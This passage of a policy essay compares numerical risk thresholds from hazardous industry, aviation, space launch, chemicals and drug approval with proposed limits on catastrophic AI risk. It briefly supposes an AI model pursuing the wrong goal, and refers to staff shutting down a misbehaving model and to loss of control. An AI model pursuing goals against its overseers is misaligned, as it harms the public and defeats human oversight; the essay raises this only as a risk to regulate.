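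Ehrhart's team did much the same when recommending limits for carrying natural gas by rail in the United States. They took the numbers from an American standard for liquefied natural gas plants, partly because those numbers fell in the middle of the range that other authorities use. If the Federal Railroad Administration adopts them, there will be one more authority in the middle of that range the next time someone surveys the limits.

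A limit copied from another regulator gains some support if the regulator adopting it first studies it and consults the public. HSE's figures also survived both public comment and close examination at the Hinkley Point inquiry. The public has lived with the limits for decades without protest, but if nearly everyone's risk is far below 1 in 10,000, that is hardly any evidence that people would put up with a risk of 1 in 10,000.

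HSE defended its figure of one in a million by comparing it with everyday dangers, but American officials had already used the number for cancer. Kelly's *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991) traces the American version to a scare over weedkiller in cranberries at Thanksgiving 1959, after which the government asked the National Cancer Institute what level of a carcinogen was safe. Mantel and Bryan (1961) provided the statistical method that became standard. They defined "virtual safety" as a risk of 1 in 100 million and gave no derivation for the number.

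The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later needed such a number for drugs given to livestock, because it had to decide how sensitive a test must be before a finding of "no residue" in meat could count as safe. According to *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, a 1985 article on the policy, the FDA reasoned that some cancer risks are too small to worry about, so the test need only detect residues that pose a larger risk. In 1977 the FDA set the limit at a lifetime risk of 1 in a million, a hundred times looser than Mantel and Bryan's. In its rule, quoted in the research notes *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, the FDA called a risk of that size "of insignificant public health concern".

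Kelly asked government agencies where the one-in-a-million figure came from, and concluded that it had "no scientific or regulatory basis". An arbitrary number can still be sensible, and a regulator has to set a threshold somewhere. But the FDA chose one in a million as a risk too small to matter, not as the most risk people will accept, so the figure's popularity is poor evidence about where the upper limit for AI should be.

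### Accidents that kill many people

For accidents that kill many people at once, regulators do not even appear to agree. These are the upper limits in the Federal Railroad Administration survey, as yearly frequencies of accidents that kill at least 10 or at least 1,000 people:

| Limit | Applies to | 10 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, dangerous goods | Communities near roads, railways and ports | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
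| US standard, liquefied natural gas | One plant | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Hong Kong | One installation | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Belgium | One installation | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands | One installation | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Switzerland | One installation, or 100 metres of road tunnel | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

Koessler and colleagues took their range for 1,000 deaths, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, from the same survey. The range is for the stricter level, below which a risk needs no further attention. The British figure, 1 in a million, seems to be a mistake, because the survey's formula for that level, 10<sup>-4</sup>/N, gives 1 in 10 million. Correcting it narrows the range from a factor of 100,000 to a factor of 10,000. The strictest and loosest upper limits in the table, however, do differ by a factor of 100,000.

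Differences in what the limits cover explain some of this. A Swiss road tunnel ten kilometres long has 100 sections, each with a limit of 1 in a billion, so the whole tunnel may reach 1 in 10 million. That is still 1,000 times stricter than the British limit. The Dutch rule for transporting dangerous goods applies to each kilometre of a route, and analysts check only the most dangerous kilometre. Ehrhart's team objected to averaging risk over distance because a long route could then pass while a short route with the same total risk failed. They recommended limiting the risk of the whole route instead.

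The rest of the gap comes mainly from a disagreement about large accidents. Under the Dutch criterion for fixed installations,

F(N) ≤ 10<sup>-3</sup>/N²

for accidents with more than 10 deaths, so the permitted frequency falls with the square of the number killed. Multiplying frequency by deaths at the Dutch limit gives 1 in 10,000 expected deaths a year for a ten-death accident, but only 1 in a million for a thousand-death accident. The British line for dangerous goods is risk neutral and gives 0.1 in both cases.

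The dispute over which slope is right is about how much worse it is to lose 1,000 people together than one at a time, so better statistics would not settle it. The terminology is also unsettled, since the survey describes a slope like Britain's as risk neutral but reports that the International Maritime Organization recommends the same slope to express risk aversion.

Because the slopes differ, the regulators disagree most about the largest accidents, which are the most relevant to catastrophic risk from AI. In the table, the loosest limit is 1,000 times the strictest at 10 deaths and 100,000 times the strictest at 1,000 deaths.

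Above a certain number of deaths, several regulators stop giving tolerable frequencies. Hong Kong and Belgium permit no accident with more than 1,000 deaths, although the Federal Railroad Administration survey notes that it is hard to prove a frequency is exactly zero. The Swiss upper limit ends at 10,000 deaths, and human extinction would kill about 800,000 times as many. HSE allowed that society may refuse some hazards because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood", but did not say how extreme they would have to be.

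## Aviation and space launch: one in a billion per flight hour

People who want strict limits on AI often cite aviation, where regulators allow a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems no more than once in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years). The limit covers each kind of failure separately, so the total risk of a crash that regulators accept is higher. They derived the limit from the accident rate at the time, without asking how many deaths passengers would accept.

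### Dividing up the accident rate

British regulators worked out the figure for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted it in 1982, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses it too. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) and EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* both give the derivation:

1. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
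2. Failures of the aircraft's own systems, such as its hydraulics or electrical power, caused about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so system failures of all kinds may cause at most one serious accident in 10 million hours.
3. Nobody can check a design against that total until engineers have put a number on every system. To avoid this, the regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures.
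4. Dividing 1 in 10 million equally among 100 failures allows each of them 1 in a billion.

EASA admits that the figure of 100 possible catastrophic failures was assumed "arbitrarily". The figure matters when regulators apply the same limit per failure to other aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to use one in a billion for electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. If an air taxi had only 20 possible catastrophic failures, its overall limit would be five times stricter than an airliner's.

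Step 2 matters more for the consistency argument. The regulators required new aircraft to match the existing safety record. An AI regulator can't do the same for extinction, because there is no record to match.

The FAA sets looser limits for less serious failures:

| Failure | Effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
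| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The aviation scale stops tightening at two deaths, so a failure that would kill two people has the same limit as one that would kill 500. The Dutch limit for hazardous plants, by contrast, keeps tightening as deaths increase. Anyone who extends the aviation scale to millions of deaths has to decide for themselves how quickly the limit should tighten.

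The limit also allows more accidents than it seems to. Suppose airlines operate 1,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, for a total of 75 million hours. A catastrophic failure that just meets the limit has about a 7% chance of happening in that fleet. If all 100 failures just meet it, the fleet can expect seven or eight accidents, not counting those caused by pilots or weather. The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate. EASA's list of outside events that engineers must consider leaves out sabotage.

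### How AI papers quote the figure

Some papers on AI drop these qualifications. Koessler and colleagues write that in American aviation, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. They don't mention that this limit applies to each failure separately. A reader could easily mistake it for the limit on all such failures combined, which is 100 times higher, or for the risk of a crash from any cause. The regulators started from an accident rate 1,000 times higher than one in a billion.

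Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority decide how often an AI system may fail in a given use. Statistical tests would then put an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate. As a precedent, they cite aviation's requirement that a safety-critical function such as flight control fail no more than once in a billion "working hours". They conclude that regulators can set verifiable numerical limits even for highly complex systems.

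Aviation doesn't support that conclusion as well as they suggest. The limit applies only to the deadly ways a function can fail, and to each of those separately. More importantly, nobody verifies one in a billion by measuring it, because a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years to complete a billion hours.

### How manufacturers show that they comply

Engineers reach such small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. In an example from the FAA, an aircraft is lost only if two parts both fail. The first can fail without anyone noticing, and is out of order one-thousandth of the time. The second fails once in a million hours. The chance of losing the aircraft is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a billion per hour. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. A fire or a maintenance error could disable both parts at once, so manufacturers also have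 to look for common causes.

The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and with rare exceptions manufacturers can't avoid this rule by showing that a failure is improbable. EASA tells engineers to assume that any one component will fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability". This is a reason for aircraft to have more than one engine, hydraulic system and flight control system.

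Another requirement covers mistakes in design. Modern software and electronics have too many possible states to test them all, so manufacturers use "development assurance", a process in which they write requirements, check that they are complete and confirm that the finished system meets them. The worse the possible consequences of a mistake, the more rigorous the process must be.

A manufacturer can also support its case by pointing to a similar system that has flown safely for years. But if service experience shows that a supposedly one-in-a-billion failure does happen, the calculated figure won't satisfy the FAA. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests where it could not find a sensible way to calculate a probability, as with equipment for emergency evacuations.

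The billion-hour figure therefore applies to what the FAA calls "statistically controllable" hazards, such as parts that break at a known rate. The AI failures that people fear most are different. A model that pursues the wrong goal has something closer to a design error, and a model that helps a terrorist is working as its user intended. In their tests, Levy and Perl similarly treat failures as random accidents and exclude deliberate attacks. They demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system, for which a regulator can at least specify the road conditions to test. Specifying everything that people might ask of a general-purpose model would be much harder.

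### The 737 MAX

Levy and Perl also report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178, aviation's main software standard. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that this record may guarantee little. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, flight-control software called MCAS worked as Boeing had designed it, but a false reading from one sensor caused it to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

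Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. A major failure is allowed to happen once in 100,000 flight hours, and the ban on single failures does not apply to it. The fatal MCAS failure was therefore never held to the one-in-a-billion limit, as it should have been.

By the time regulators grounded the 737 MAX, the fleet had made about half a million flights, or perhaps 1 to 1.5 million flight hours. False sensor readings had set off MCAS on three known flights, including one the day before the first crash, when the crew recovered. That is roughly two or three activations per million hours, well within the ten per million that the FAA allows for a major failure. Boeing's error was to classify the failure as major when it was catastrophic, and for a catastrophic failure the rate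 was more than 1,000 times too high.

The FAA issued its current guidance in 2024 in response to an instruction from Congress in a law passed after the crashes. The guidance puts more emphasis on documenting how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond. Manufacturers should verify that a crew will recognise a warning and have time to act on it. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to put a number on pilot error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the safety analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly.

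An AI company that counts on its staff to notice a misbehaving model and shut it down makes an assumption much like Boeing's. A calculated risk of one in a billion would mean little if it depended on an untested assumption of this kind.

### Limits for rocket launches

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches, and for these it directly limits the harm to people. The current rule, in the eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, sets two main limits for each launch. The expected number of casualties among the public must not exceed 1 in 10,000, and no individual member of the public may face a risk above 1 in a million. Casualties include serious injuries as well as deaths. People working at neighbouring launch sites have looser limits of 2 in 10,000 for the group and 1 in 100,000 for each person.

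The limit for the public as a whole is risk neutral. A 1-in-10,000 chance of one casualty just meets it, and so does a 1-in-10-million chance of 1,000 casualties. An operator can satisfy a separate provision on severe accidents by being ready to abort the flight, which usually means destroying the rocket, or by demonstrating that the rocket is reliable enough. Otherwise, the operator has to show that any reasonably foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties, however unlikely the failure is.

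A limit of that form might suit AI better than a limit on probability. Regulators could ask how much damage a model would do if its safeguards failed, without first agreeing on how likely that failure is. The damage would still be difficult to estimate, but tests of a model's abilities provide some evidence.

Both main limits apply per launch, so neither restricts the total risk from a busy launch site. A neighbour exposed to the maximum individual risk from each of 100 launches a year would face a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. That equals HSE's upper limit for the British public, although HSE's limit covers only deaths.

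### Three limits become one

Until 2016 the FAA had separate collective risk limits for falling debris, toxic gas and blast, each set at 30 expected casualties per million launches. A launch could therefore meet all three limits with a total of 90 per million. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced them with a single limit of 100 per million for the three hazards combined.

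The change was larger than it looks because the FAA wrote the new limit as 1 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, having decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to justify more than one significant figure. An estimate of 149 per million rounds down to this limit and so meets it. A launch's total risk could therefore rise by about two-thirds, and the risk from a launch whose only hazard was debris could rise from 30 to 149 per million, nearly five times the old limit.

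The FAA had based its original limits on the Air Force's. In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches, the Air Force concluded that it could move to 100 per million for all three hazards without harming public safety, and NASA adopted the same limit that year. The FAA followed them, partly because some commercial flights that NASA wanted to send to the International Space Station would have exceeded the old limits. It also expected to save itself and the industry between $8 million and $17 million by issuing fewer waivers.

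But 5,000 launches are too few to show that the looser limit is as safe as the old ones. If every launch had carried the maximum risk allowed, the expected number of casualties would have been 0.45 under the three old limits combined and 0.5 under the new one, so the most likely result in both cases was no casualties.

The FAA used this reasoning to reject a different request, from the launch company Orbital Sciences, for a looser limit on individual risk based on the highest risk that anyone had faced in past launches. The FAA replied that with a limit of 1 in a million and only a few thousand launches in the country's history, one would expect no casualties, so their absence is not a reason to relax the limit. The same objection applies to an AI company that cites several years without a catastrophe as evidence that its limits are too strict. If the risk were 1% a year, five years without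 a catastrophe would still be 95% likely.

### What Australians want

The best evidence that the public wants AI held to aviation's standard is Noetel's survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flight. The survey led to the claim that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial flight by expert forecasters' estimates, and 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025.

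Noetel's article doesn't show how the researchers got these ratios, but they make sense as comparisons of yearly deaths. The article's estimates of a 2% to 12% risk of catastrophe match the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament, which defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The tournament also asked about extinction. Suppose that there are 8 billion people, that a catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of them, and that the risk is spread over 75 years:

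| | Expert forecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, including extinction | 2.13% | 12% |
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 44 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 590,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of aviation's 150 deaths a year | 3,900 | 28,000 |

The results are so close to 4,000 and 30,000 that the researchers probably calculated those figures this way. If so, they compared the same measure, deaths per year, for AI and aviation. But aviation's total depends on how much people fly. If the number of flights doubled and flying stayed equally safe, AI would appear half as risky as before.

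The result also depends heavily on the choice of precedent. Spread over 8 billion people, the forecast of 590,000 deaths a year is an annual individual risk of about 1 in 14,000. That is just inside HSE's upper limit for the public, even though the same forecast makes AI 4,000 times worse than aviation. However, HSE would also consider how many people could die at once.

The 94% figure is less informative than it seems, because respondents weren't told what they would have to give up to meet the standard. Few people would say they want AI to be more dangerous than flying if greater safety required no sacrifice. It's also unclear whether respondents were thinking of a chatbot, a self-driving car or a system that could threaten humanity.

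Other questions did mention a trade-off. Noetel reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

The last result means that about half did not rule out a 1% risk, which is far above what aviation allows. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample wanted AI to be as safe as flying but did not rule out a 1% chance of catastrophe for a large enough benefit. So the survey is good evidence that most Australians would accept slower progress in return for lower risk, but weak evidence that they would insist on aviation's standard once they knew what they might have to give up for it.

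## Chemicals and medicines: lifetime cancer limits and approval by benefit

Cancer can take decades to develop, so American limits on cancer-causing chemicals usually cover a lifetime or a career. Regulators of medicines set no general limit on risk. They ask whether a drug will do more good than harm to the people who take it, and they have approved drugs that kill several per cent of patients. People in AI policy also invoke drug approval when they argue for or against "an FDA for AI".

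### Benzene in the air

Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and a raw material for plastics, causes leukaemia. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must regulate such air pollutants in two steps. The EPA first decides what risk is acceptable, considering only health. It then sets the legal standard, which must leave an "ample margin of safety", and at this point it may also consider cost and technology. In *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), usually called the benzene rule, the EPA put a number on each step:

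1. It presumes that a risk is acceptable if the most exposed person has no more than about a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting cancer from the pollutant. This imaginary person lives near the plant and breathes the highest concentration in the EPA's model, day and night, for 70 years.
2. It then tries to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million.

The 1 in 10,000 limit is only a presumption. The EPA may reject a smaller risk if a great many people would bear it, and may accept a somewhat larger one. It considered relying on a single number, such as one cancer case a year in total, but decided against this because of a survey of other hazards. Lifetime risks of premature death in the survey ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, and the EPA concluded that no single factor separated the acceptable risks from the rest.

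The EPA's decisions on benzene show both steps. Some storage tanks exposed their nearest neighbours to a risk of up to 4 in 10,000, and the EPA required controls that cut it to 3 in 100,000. Plants making ethylbenzene and styrene, two other industrial chemicals, posed a risk of 2 in 100,000 to the most exposed person and caused about one cancer nationwide every 300 years. Further controls would have cost $200,000 a year, or $60 million for each cancer prevented even if they had removed the risk entirely, and the EPA did not require them.

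The benzene rule suits a hazard that endangers some people much more than others. Extinction would endanger everyone equally, so a regulator of AI would have to choose between the rule's two figures. The EPA's reasoning favours the stricter one, because it calls for tolerating less risk when many people are exposed. However, when the EPA (1988) proposed the framework, it said that the framework would not apply to its other programmes, since the court had interpreted only one statute.

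### Benzene at work and carcinogens in food

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 because OSHA had not first shown that the old one left workers with a significant risk. The lead opinion gave the examples of a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, which clearly isn't significant, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour, which a reasonable person might well consider significant. OSHA has used 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life as its benchmark ever since.

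That figure is the risk at which OSHA can be confident of its power to act, although people sometimes mistake it for the risk OSHA accepts. Once OSHA acts, it has to reduce the risk as far as is feasible. For benzene, that still left a large risk: OSHA reissued the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, although it estimated that a career at that level would kill about 10 workers in 1,000, ten times the benchmark.

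Congress took a different approach to food in the Delaney Clause of 1958, which forbids any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. In the 1980s the FDA tried to approve Orange No. 17, a cosmetic dye covered by a similar clause for colourings. The agency put the lifetime risk at 1 in 19 billion, which implied roughly a 1-in-80 chance of a single cancer in the entire US population. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the law allowed no exception even for a risk this small. Congress exempted pesticide residues in 1996, but the rule still applies to additives. In January 2025 the FDA used it to ban the food dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that, according to the FDA, doesn't occur in humans.

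If the risk is spread evenly over the period, the limits convert to yearly figures as follows:

| Rule | Figure as written | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, most exposed neighbour | 1 in 10,000 over 70 years | 1 in 700,000 |
| EPA, goal for most people | 1 in 1 million over 70 years | 1 in 70 million |
| OSHA, benchmark for a significant risk | 1 in 1,000 over 45 years | 1 in 45,000 |
| OSHA, benzene at the legal limit | 10 in 1,000 over 45 years | 1 in 4,500 |
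| Delaney Clause, food additives | None | None |

American law allows a benzene worker more than 150 times the yearly risk that the EPA presumes acceptable for a plant's nearest neighbour. (The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the EPA counts cancers and OSHA counts deaths.) There are reasons for the gap, even though two such different limits on one chemical in one country look like a clear example of needless conflict. The worker gets a wage in return for the risk, and a factory that uses benzene can't easily keep it out of its own air. Other differences are harder to defend, such as stricter rules for new chemicals than for old ones.

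Anyone who says that no chance of extinction from AI is acceptable wants something like a Delaney Clause for AI. The problem, as the Orange No. 17 case shows, is that a ban on all risk treats a 1 in 19 billion chance of harm the same as a 1 in 10 chance. Behrens and Özcan compare safety regulation in four industries in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They point out that the only way to reduce the risk from advanced AI to zero is to prohibit it. Some people do want to prohibit it, but they need an argument that the risk is large or that the benefits are small, and the food law doesn't provide one.

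### How regulators approve medicines

Two disasters shaped American drug approval. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI in a similar way, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to object. After the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962 and required trials to show that a drug is effective as well as safe.

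The second requirement allowed regulators to weigh benefit against risk. According to Behrens and Özcan, manufacturers in the United States, Denmark and Japan all have to show that a product's benefits to patients outweigh its harms, and regulators judge each product separately. They add that the FDA sets upper limits on the rate of adverse events. But no single limit could explain how the FDA treated the following two products.

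In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Within a year doctors had reported cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. Later studies estimated the extra risk at about 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants. Doctors can usually treat the blockage, and few infants die of it. The manufacturer still withdrew the vaccine in October 1999, as official advisers dropped their recommendation to use it.

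In 1992 the FDA approved aldesleukin, a manufactured version of an immune-system protein, for kidney cancer that has spread. The drug killed 11 of the 255 patients in the trials (about 4%), and tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 37 (about 15%).

Aldesleukin was therefore more than 400 times as likely to kill a patient as RotaShield was to give an infant a treatable illness. Few people would call this a double standard, because the cancer patients were likely to die soon without treatment and had few other options, while the infants were healthy and rotavirus killed only a few dozen American children a year. In poorer countries, rotavirus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, and the vaccine might well have saved many more children there than it harmed.

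These cases raise problems for two of the arguments from consistency. Under the argument for strictness, the tolerable level of risk depends only on how severe the harm would be, whatever the benefits. Drug regulators do weigh benefits, and they seem to be right. The no-standard argument depends on there being no good explanation for widely different tolerances, but the differences here are easy to explain.

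### An FDA for AI

Drug approval is attractive as a model mainly because it puts the burden of proof on the company. Behrens and Özcan found the same arrangement in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, where governments decide what risk is acceptable and companies have to prove that they meet the standard. Their details are less reliable. They present the NRC's nuclear benchmarks as requirements and include a limit on large releases that the NRC had dropped. AI companies, by contrast, set their own limits, and the limits differ. In late 2024, Anthropic's policy was to stop developing a model if it could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. OpenAI's policy allowed development of such a model to continue as long as the company did not release it.

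Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposes that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, should need approval before putting them on the market. It argues that these models could be as dangerous as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. *Certified Safe* works out a procedure in more detail, although it borrows more from aircraft certification than from drugs:

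1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power asks for permission first, and estimates how the model's abilities will grow.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer designs an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments. If the model passes, the regulator states the conditions under which the company may release it.
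4. The developer keeps up agreed safety and security measures after release.

Drug companies also test in stages, first on a few dozen volunteers and eventually on thousands of patients. An AI company can similarly give a model to a small group of users before releasing it to everyone else.

For a few weeks in 2026, the White House seemed interested in approving AI models the way the FDA approves drugs. Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In May, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said future models should reach the public only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order Trump signed in June was much weaker. It invites developers to show the government their most capable models for up to 30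 days before giving them to selected partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order also rules out using its provisions to create mandatory licensing, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Even the drug law of 1938 was stronger, since it required companies to submit their evidence and let the FDA reject a drug.

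By July the administration was considering an independent regulator with input from industry, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). In September David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told a G20 meeting that an FDA for AI would be "a disaster". But in October Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style system (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026).

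Sacks's main objection was speed. IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026) quotes the argument that new medicines and aircraft can take years to approve, while AI companies release new models every two months. This is a serious objection to copying the FDA's timetable. But much of the delay in medicine comes from waiting to see whether patients get better or worse, whereas developers can test many copies of a model at once. *Certified Safe* also proposes starting the process before training, so that much of the work is done by the time the model is finished. The larger problem, which the paper acknowledges, is that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or design reliable experiments to test them.

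Another objection is that delay also harms people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could do more harm than holding back a treatment for a disease, because the model could help with diagnosis, drug discovery and much else. That may be true, but a regulator who weighs benefit against risk would have to consider those benefits. Critics have long accused the FDA of worrying more about people harmed by bad drugs than about people who die waiting for good ones, and an AI regulator could easily make the same mistake.

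AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024), which summarises a discussion among experts on medicine and AI, takes nearly the opposite view of benefits. It argues that companies have produced little clear evidence of what their products do for society, and that regulators should require it. Drug trials compare a new drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. By the same logic, a new model should get credit only for the good it does beyond existing models, which may not be much if the upgrade is small.

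### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a drug, a general-purpose model has no stated use. The FDA could approve aldesleukin for one kind of cancer because the trials covered that cancer. The AI Now Institute concludes that drug-style approval works best for particular applications of AI, and that it may be impossible to identify every possible harm from a base model in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute shares some of this worry but still wants approval for the base model, because its risks can spread to every product built on it. This seems right for catastrophic risks. If a model can help someone build a weapon, a regulator who checks only the medical and legal products built on it will probably miss the danger.

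Consent is a deeper difference. A patient who took aldesleukin accepted a 4% risk of death in return for a 15% chance that the tumours would shrink, and nobody else shared the risk. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the users of an AI system from the people on whom they use it, who often have less power and no say. With a catastrophic risk, the second group includes everyone. So the FDA's tolerance for deadly cancer drugs suggests at most that people may take large risks with their own lives, and is no precedent for letting an AI company run a 4% risk of killing everybody.

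Some medical risks fall on bystanders. Until 2000, many American children received an oral polio vaccine that contained a live, weakened virus. In its later years it paralysed about eight people a year, including some who had never taken it and had caught the virus from a vaccinated child. That is a yearly risk of about 1 in 30 million for the average American. The United States still stopped using the vaccine, because polio had disappeared from the country and an injected vaccine did not carry the risk.

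Trials can also miss rare harms. If *n* people take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, we can be 95% confident only that the true risk is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 people. About 10,000 infants received the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield in trials before the FDA licensed it. Five of them developed intussusception, as did one of about 4,600 who received a placebo, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

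AI developers can run far more tests than that, but they also need far lower rates of failure. Suppose a model completes 30,000 test tasks without causing a disaster. This shows that the risk is below about 1 in 10,000 per task, if real tasks resemble the test. If people then give the model a billion tasks a day, the test doesn't rule out 100,000 disasters a day. Developers also can't run a separate trial for disasters that depend on how the whole world responds to a model, such as a pandemic or a loss of control, because the trial would have to involve the whole world.

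Drug regulators deal with rare harms mainly by monitoring for them after approval. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends drug monitoring as a model for AI because in both fields most incidents are minor, but a few are severe and need a rapid response. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, whose outputs vary. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That could be sensible for a device that sometimes gives a patient bad advice. Monitoring caught the problem with RotaShield after a small number of reports, and doctors stopped using it, but regulators couldn't learn from a first case of human extinction.

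### Using the method without the numbers

Defenders of the medical model can reply that they want to borrow its method, not its numbers. The method is to ask who benefits, who bears the risk and what the alternatives are, and it applies both to a 4% risk of death from a cancer drug and to a 1-in-10,000 risk from a vaccine. A regulator could ask the same questions about a frontier model and reach a very different figure. Behrens and Özcan similarly conclude that how much risk to accept is largely a judgement about trade-offs, which governments should make by building agreement about the public interest, not by calculation alone.

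The question about alternatives may be the most useful for AI, because one alternative to releasing a model now is to release it later. Suppose another year of safety work would lower the chance that a model kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. That would reduce expected deaths by 8 million. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented only if the model could prevent more than about one in eight of those deaths during the year. A regulator could make this comparison without first setting a maximum tolerable risk. But the 0.1 figure is invented, and for the reasons above, no trial could measure the real figure.

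## Old and new hazards: grandfathering and the charge of bias against AI

Many safety laws hold new hazards to stricter limits than old hazards that do equal harm, without comparing the two as a doctor compares a new drug with existing treatments. This new-risk bias often takes the form of grandfathering, which exempts what already exists from a rule that binds newcomers. If the same bias affects AI regulation, advocates of leniency have a stronger argument than pointing to road deaths. They can say that strict limits on AI are inconsistent and also leave people exposed to worse existing hazards.

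### Old power plants

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 limited emissions from new power plants and left most existing plants to the states. Large coal boilers begun after 1971 could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. In 1977 Congress added a permit process, New Source Review, under which new boilers also had to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise emit. In practice this required a scrubber, which cleans the exhaust gas. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites an official estimate of $25 million to $150 million for fitting one to a 100-megawatt boiler. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners substantially modified them.

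Lawmakers expected the exemption to gradually end as old plants retired, which they assumed would happen after about 30 years of operation. But more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018. Duke Energy had exempt plants that by the late 1980s were often or always out of service. It replaced parts of the boilers rather than scrapping the plants, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

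Some of these boilers might have lasted anyway, so economists have compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, allowing for differences such as size and local rules. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2022 working paper, found that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. At those rates, a boiler's average remaining life would rise from 25 years to 62. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. The study estimates the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, compared with up to $65 billion in the working paper, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

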